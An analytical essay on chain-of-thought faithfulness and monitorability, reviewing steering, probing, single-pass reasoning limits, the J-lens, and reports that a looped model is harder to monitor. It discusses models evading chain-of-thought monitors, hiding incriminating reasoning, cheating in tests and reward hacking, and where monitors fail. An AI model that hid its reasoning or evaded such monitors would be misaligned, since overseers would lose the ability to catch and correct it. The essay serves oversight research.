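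The self-checks look more genuine here than in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in MMLU chains where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other chains. The difference is real, but too small to justify the abstract's statement that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The steps also didn't reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's prediction. The order varied with the model, the dataset and the length of the window they used.

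The probe can also show when a chain has stopped being useful. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens when it stopped once the probe reached 95% confidence. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence kept 97% of the accuracy with half the tokens. So even where the written reasoning contributes to the answer, much of it comes after the answer is largely settled.

### Steering a model to mention a hint

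A chain of thought can be unfaithful because it includes decorative steps, which don't affect the answer, or because it leaves out something that does. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can correct these omissions.

The researchers added a hint pointing to a wrong option to multiple-choice questions from BBH, GPQA and MMLU. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a clue about how the grading works or an improper insider tip. A language model then judged whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. The basic vector was the difference between the mean activations for chains that mentioned the hint and chains that did not. The researchers also made vectors from template sentences and trained others to make the model write a chosen reply. In one version, that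 reply referred only to hints in general.

Steering reliably increased mentions only in Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models. Gemma 3 4B hardly changed, and Qwen3.5 9B improved slightly on GPQA but not on the other two sets. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B with the professor's opinion as the hint. The last column gives the share of hint-matching answers whose chain of thought didn't mention the hint.

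| Questions | Began to mention the hint | Stopped mentioning it | Net change | Unmentioned use, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 31% to 5% |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 33% to 23% |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 39% to 37% |

On MMLU, the model chose the hinted option about as often with steering as without it. Across 160 test questions, the number of answers that used the hint without mentioning it fell from about 16 to 3, but accuracy also fell by seven points. On GPQA, the net gain is within the margin of error, and most of it came from replies that didn't choose the hinted option.

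Where steering worked, the origin of the vector made little difference. A vector made with one hint or set of questions worked about as well on another. For Qwen3.5, even vectors made with question sets where they had no effect increased mentions on GPQA. The four ways of making a vector also gave similar results, although the trained vectors were almost perpendicular to the mean-difference ones. Tripling the steering strength changed little for Gemma 3 12B.

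Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as broad transfer. But the effect barely depends on the vector's source, direction or strength, which we would also expect if many disturbances made this model more likely to mention the hint. A random vector of the same length would have tested this, but they compared only their four kinds of vector. The MMLU result is hard to attribute to random disturbance, since almost ten times as many chains began to mention the hint as stopped. Random disturbance is a plausible explanation for the GPQA result, where the numbers that started and stopped are close.

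A model can also mention a hint without reasoning with it, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, even steps that mentioned the cue usually had no lasting effect on the model's chance of success. So a vector could make a model disclose what influenced its answer while the rest of the written reasoning still played no part in producing it. That would help someone looking for hidden influences, but it wouldn't make the model work out its answer in the text.

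## Unwritten reasoning and what overseers can read

A model can do without its written steps only if it can do the same work in its activations. In theory, a model can complete only a limited number of steps in its activations before it writes anything, and the models researchers have tested usually complete far fewer.

### What fits in one pass

Each layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it computed for the current token and earlier ones. A model with 40 layers therefore has 40 rounds in which one result can build on another. A longer prompt gives each round more to process in parallel, but it doesn't add rounds. To get a result from the last layer back to the first, the model has to write a token, which becomes input to the first layer on the next pass.

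Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what this means for the problems a transformer can solve. A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, provided it can count and can grow wider for longer inputs.

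Written tokens enlarge the class, and how much depends on their number. If the input has length n, about log n written tokens add very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem where so few would help. With a number of tokens proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and tracks which state it is in. If the number can grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These gains assume a slightly idealised transformer. The claim that a single pass can't imitate every finite-state machine also rests on a widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹.

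*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares problems that look alike but fall on different sides of this line. (This is a different group from the He, Xiong and colleagues who steered Llama with one SAE feature.) One problem is equivalent to moving a hand around a dial with 60 marks. Starting from 0, moves of 50, 25 and 40 total 115, so the hand ends at 55. Because the order of the moves doesn't matter, a model can add them all at once and take the remainder after dividing by 60, and it can do this in one pass for a list of any length.

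The other problem also has 60 states, but the order matters. For example, five cups start in the order ABCDE. Shuffle x moves the third cup to the front, and shuffle y moves the fifth cup to third place. Doing x and then y gives CAEBD, while doing y and then x gives EABCD, so totals don't determine the final arrangement. If the conjecture holds, no fixed number of layers is enough to find it for lists of every length.

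The words "every length" matter because a model could handle a long list in few rounds. It could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, turning 128 shuffles into 64, then 32, and so on, and finish in seven rounds. A model with dozens of layers is therefore not limited to dozens of steps. He, Fan and colleagues trained small transformers to give the state after each shuffle without writing a chain. In one pass, a two-layer model tracked about 8 shuffles, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. Models that wrote down the state after every shuffle got every list right, up to the longest tested, 128 shuffles. When filler replaced the written states, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

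So the location claim can't be true of all reasoning. An ordinary transformer can solve a long enough problem of this kind only by working through it in text. The theorem is much less informative about problems of everyday size, which a large model might be able to solve within its layers.

### How far tested models get

He, Fan and colleagues also put the problems into words, as rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations, and gave them to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With a full chain of thought, the largest model named the right orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler in place of the chain, no model got more than 3% right at any length.

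He, Fan and colleagues present this as confirmation of their theory. But without a chain, the models did just as badly on the version that works like the dial, which one pass can solve in principle, so the number of layers can't be what stopped them there. The small transformers show a similar gap. Those trained to write down only some of the states, with two or more shuffles per written step, never did better than guessing, although four layers can track about 30 shuffles. Training seems to have failed to find a method that the network had enough layers to carry out.

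Newer models have the same weakness. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Both were close to perfect at finding the largest item in a list and at checking whether two sequences match. On harder problems, their accuracy fell to the level of guessing as the lists grew. One of the harder problems was deciding which of two symbols is more common, which a TC⁰ circuit can do with a single gate. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on all the problems, and on the hard ones its token use grew in proportion to the length of the list.

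A more familiar test uses questions that require linking several facts. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well their words overlap with the correct answer. When the question needed one fact from the supplied text, direct answers averaged 0.90 and answers with a chain of thought 0.96. With two linked facts the scores were 0.29 and 0.81, and with three they were 0.17 and 0.63. Text length also mattered. On two-fact questions, scores for direct answers fell from 0.57 with the shortest texts to 0.10 with texts sixteen times as long, so finding the facts was much of the difficulty.

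How a model learned two facts also affects whether it can combine them without writing out its reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was real. Correct direct answers to two-link questions about real things may therefore be weak evidence of a general ability to reason without writing, and failures on invented facts may lead us to underestimate that ability.

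*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) provides the one comparison across several generations of models. In its task, several branches of equal length leave a central node. The model receives the links, the centre and the last node of one branch, and has to name the first node after the centre on that branch. If the branch runs 5, 8, 2, 6 with 5 at the centre, the model must trace 6 back to 2 and 2 back to 8, then answer 8. Xu and colleagues count this as three steps. The table gives the greatest depth at which each model learned to beat guessing.

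| Model | How it learned the task | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning turned off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

A model passes at a given depth if it does detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches, so GPT-5.4's result of seven steps doesn't mean it can do seven reliably. But seven may also be too low, because OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, and fine-tuning did at least as well as examples in every other large model. Taken at face value, the gain is two steps in the 19 months between the GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 versions tested. That is slow, but it is based on one puzzle, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

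More importantly, these limits apply to what the models discovered for themselves. Each model trained on problems of only one depth and got credit only for the right final answer. Models that had learned the five-step problem could then do up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps failed to learn them. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers managed at least 15 steps in one pass because their training mixed shallow problems with deep ones. A developer could presumably train a large model the same way and increase its capacity for unwritten planning without changing its architecture.

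Today's reasoning models still depend heavily on what they write when solving ordinary mathematics problems. He, Fan and colleagues replaced the whole chain with filler and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by between 52 and 60 percentage points for three distilled DeepSeek models and Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 82 points. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500, with the largest model solving the most. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar situation, since these models normally think before they answer. The result is still consistent with the earlier finding that deleting a single step rarely matters, because a model can need the chain as a whole even if many of its sentences are redundant.

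Shuffling the sentences of the chain lowered scores by at most 4.5 points. According to He, Fan and colleagues, this is because the model only has to find the sentence that states the answer. The result shows where the last pass gets the answer, but not whether the earlier sentences describe how the model reached it.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) finds that, across 15 results, chain-of-thought helps more on tasks to which the researchers assigned greater serial depth (rank correlation 0.66). This supports the general picture, but they enforced direct answers with short length limits, which still allow several forward passes.

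### Concepts that never reach the text

If models can do a few steps internally, it would be useful to see the intermediate results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a way to do this. The paper comes from Anthropic and mainly studies the company's own Claude models.

The starting point is the main fault of the logit lens, that it skips the later layers. Suppose activations have two entries, and at the last layer the first stands for "cat" and the second for "dog". If the layers in between swap the entries, the logit lens reads a middle activation of (3, 0) as "cat", although its effect will be to make the model say "dog". The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the activation alters the last layer's activations, at the same token and at later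 ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J, and the reading is

lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(J·h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W turns it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. In the toy case, J swaps the entries back and the lens gives "dog". Because of the averaging, the top words are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts, whether or not it outputs them this time.

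When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the count. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" at the matching points, though neither word appears in the prompt or the reply. In other examples, the readings reflected a bug in code the model was reading, or an attempt to slip instructions to the model through a search result. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

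Readings like these could be by-products that the model never uses, so the interventions matter more. In one kind, the researchers swap an activation's strengths along two word directions and leave the rest unchanged. For example, an activation with strength 4 for "Paris" and 1 for "Rome" ends up with 1 for "Paris" and 4 for "Rome". Each direction raises the chance of its own word by construction, so the model saying "Rome" after the swap would prove little. A switch from France to Italy when the model has to name the country would be stronger evidence.

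The other kind of experiment suppressed the J-space, the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can account for. The model still wrote fluently, understood its input and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Because it remained fluent, general damage is a less likely explanation, and the result is good evidence that models use unwritten concepts as intermediate steps.

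This supports the location claim only for short chains of inference, because the process Gurnee and colleagues describe takes place within a single forward pass and has to fit into its layers. They also call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. An empty reading therefore doesn't prove that no reasoning took place.

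### Hidden triggers and hidden reasoning

He, Xiong and colleagues report that steering a model's activations could make it write out its reasoning even when the prompt told it not to think. Someone who sees only the prompt and the reply may not know why the model reasoned, because the cause was in the activations and doesn't appear in the text.

This can happen without anyone intervening while the model runs, because the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained are constants that a developer could build into the model before releasing it. Mack's search for hidden abilities is useful to auditors because a small internal change may also be enough to bring out an ability that no prompt has revealed.

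Hidden reasoning consists of steps that produce the answer but don't appear in the text. When the steered Mistral solved the gift-bag problem, its trigger was hidden, but it wrote out both multiplications, so a reader can check them. If an unsteered model had been asked the question and given only the right answer, $24, the trigger would have been an ordinary question and the reasoning would have been hidden.

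The steering experiments that start chains of thought provide evidence of hidden triggers but little evidence of hidden reasoning, because accuracy rose mostly when the replies grew longer. A fixed vector can greatly change what a model does with its layers, but it adds no layers, so it can't give a single pass more sequential steps. The vector that Zhao and colleagues found is a harder case, because it can change whether the model uses a written step without changing the step itself.

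Hidden triggers and hidden reasoning call for different precautions. An overseer guarding against hidden triggers needs a record of which weights produced the reply and whether anyone altered the activations. A company running its own model can keep this record, but a customer who sees only text has to trust the company. Even a complete record would not help with hidden reasoning, which requires tests of how the text relates to the answer.

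### The case for reading chains of thought

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that developers should use the written chain of thought as a safety measure while they can. The paper has 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They propose automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious passages, so that the developer can block an action, replace it or have a person review it. Models caught cheating in tests have often revealed it in their chains of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

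"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons why overseers might be able to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. The first is necessity: on hard enough tasks, a model needs the chain as working memory, so some of the reasoning it relies on has to pass through the text. The second is propensity: on easier tasks, a model may write its reasoning down anyway, out of habit. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how much each has contributed to the success so far.

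The steering results suggest that propensity is a weaker reason than necessity to expect a model to write out its reasoning. A small internal change can make a model write steps it would have left out, and Venhoff and colleagues made behaviours such as backtracking rarer by subtracting a vector. Training could presumably also make written reasoning rarer without anyone intending it, for example by rewarding short replies. Necessity is a stronger reason because it comes from the architecture, but it applies to fewer cases than the word implies. The measurements above show that a model can carry out a few steps in one pass, and Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions may need no more than that.

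Even where a chain is necessary, the argument guarantees only that the text contains information the model uses, not that the information is complete or that people can understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores chains on legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Korbak and colleagues expect chains to be legible by default because models learn from human text. They warn that longer reinforcement learning could make chains less legible, and that training a model to produce acceptable-looking chains could make them less faithful to its reasoning. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

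They also warn about new architectures. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) offers a measure of this risk. Opaque serial depth is the longest sequence of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can do without passing through readable text. For a pass through L layers, with T tokens and D numbers in each activation, it grows no faster than

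L·(log T + log D)

Doubling the number of layers doubles this bound on depth, while making the text twice as long hardly changes it. The depth rises drastically if a model feeds its activations back into itself instead of written tokens, because the longest chain of computation then no longer passes through words.

Looped transformers are an intermediate case. They run the same layers several times before producing each token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) calculates that repeating the whole pass k times multiplies the depth by k, so 60 layers run four times would count as 240 layers. With a fixed number of loops, the theorem still holds for long enough problems, but the model can handle longer problems before it has to write out its reasoning.

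This stopped being hypothetical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra amid reports that it is a looped transformer. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they feared other companies would adopt the technique and take it further. They did not claim that the loops necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

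According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

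OpenAI bases this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and the model sometimes succeeded. The company saw no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is what we would expect if propensity had weakened but necessity had not. It isn't proof, because OpenAI may have failed to detect hidden reasoning that was there.

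OpenAI also reports that Astra behaved better overall than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the monitors behind those flags relied on the chain of thought, part of the drop could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to see. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

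### Checking activations as well

Overseers can try to detect unwritten reasoning by reading the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues tried their lens on two models that had deliberately been given bad behaviour. It produced readings such as "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to score well with biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one disposed to write malicious code. In other experiments, which required access to the activations, they removed representations like "fake" and "fictional" that seemed to reflect the model's recognition that it was being tested. This could bring out malicious tendencies that the model had otherwise concealed.

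These readings are hard to interpret. Most of the supposed reasoning features that Ma and colleagues examined responded to wording. The word "trick" might likewise appear in a reading because a program contains a clever shortcut, or because the user asked about card tricks. Gurnee and colleagues linked some of their readings to what the model does by showing that removing the concepts changed its behaviour. But researchers have to show that link for each concept and kind of task, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know in advance which words to look for.

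When misbehaviour is rare, even a fairly accurate check can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and a check catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million replies it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Such a check would be a poor basis for accusing a model of deception. It could still be useful if responding to an alarm takes little effort, a point Korbak and colleagues make about chain-of-thought monitors, where the response can simply be to have the model try again.

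Training can also change the readings. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space during uninterrupted work, and its behaviour improved. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so they contributed to it. A developer who trained directly against an activation check would have less reason to trust the check, because the model might learn to pass it without behaving any better.

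The two kinds of check at least have different weaknesses. A chain-of-thought monitor is weakest on short tasks, where the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. On those tasks, the relevant steps have to fit into a few layers, and reading single concepts from the activations has the best chance of catching them. To find out how much the activations add, one could run both checks on a mix of harmful actions that need little reasoning and harmless replies on the same subjects, then count the harmful actions that only the activation check catches.
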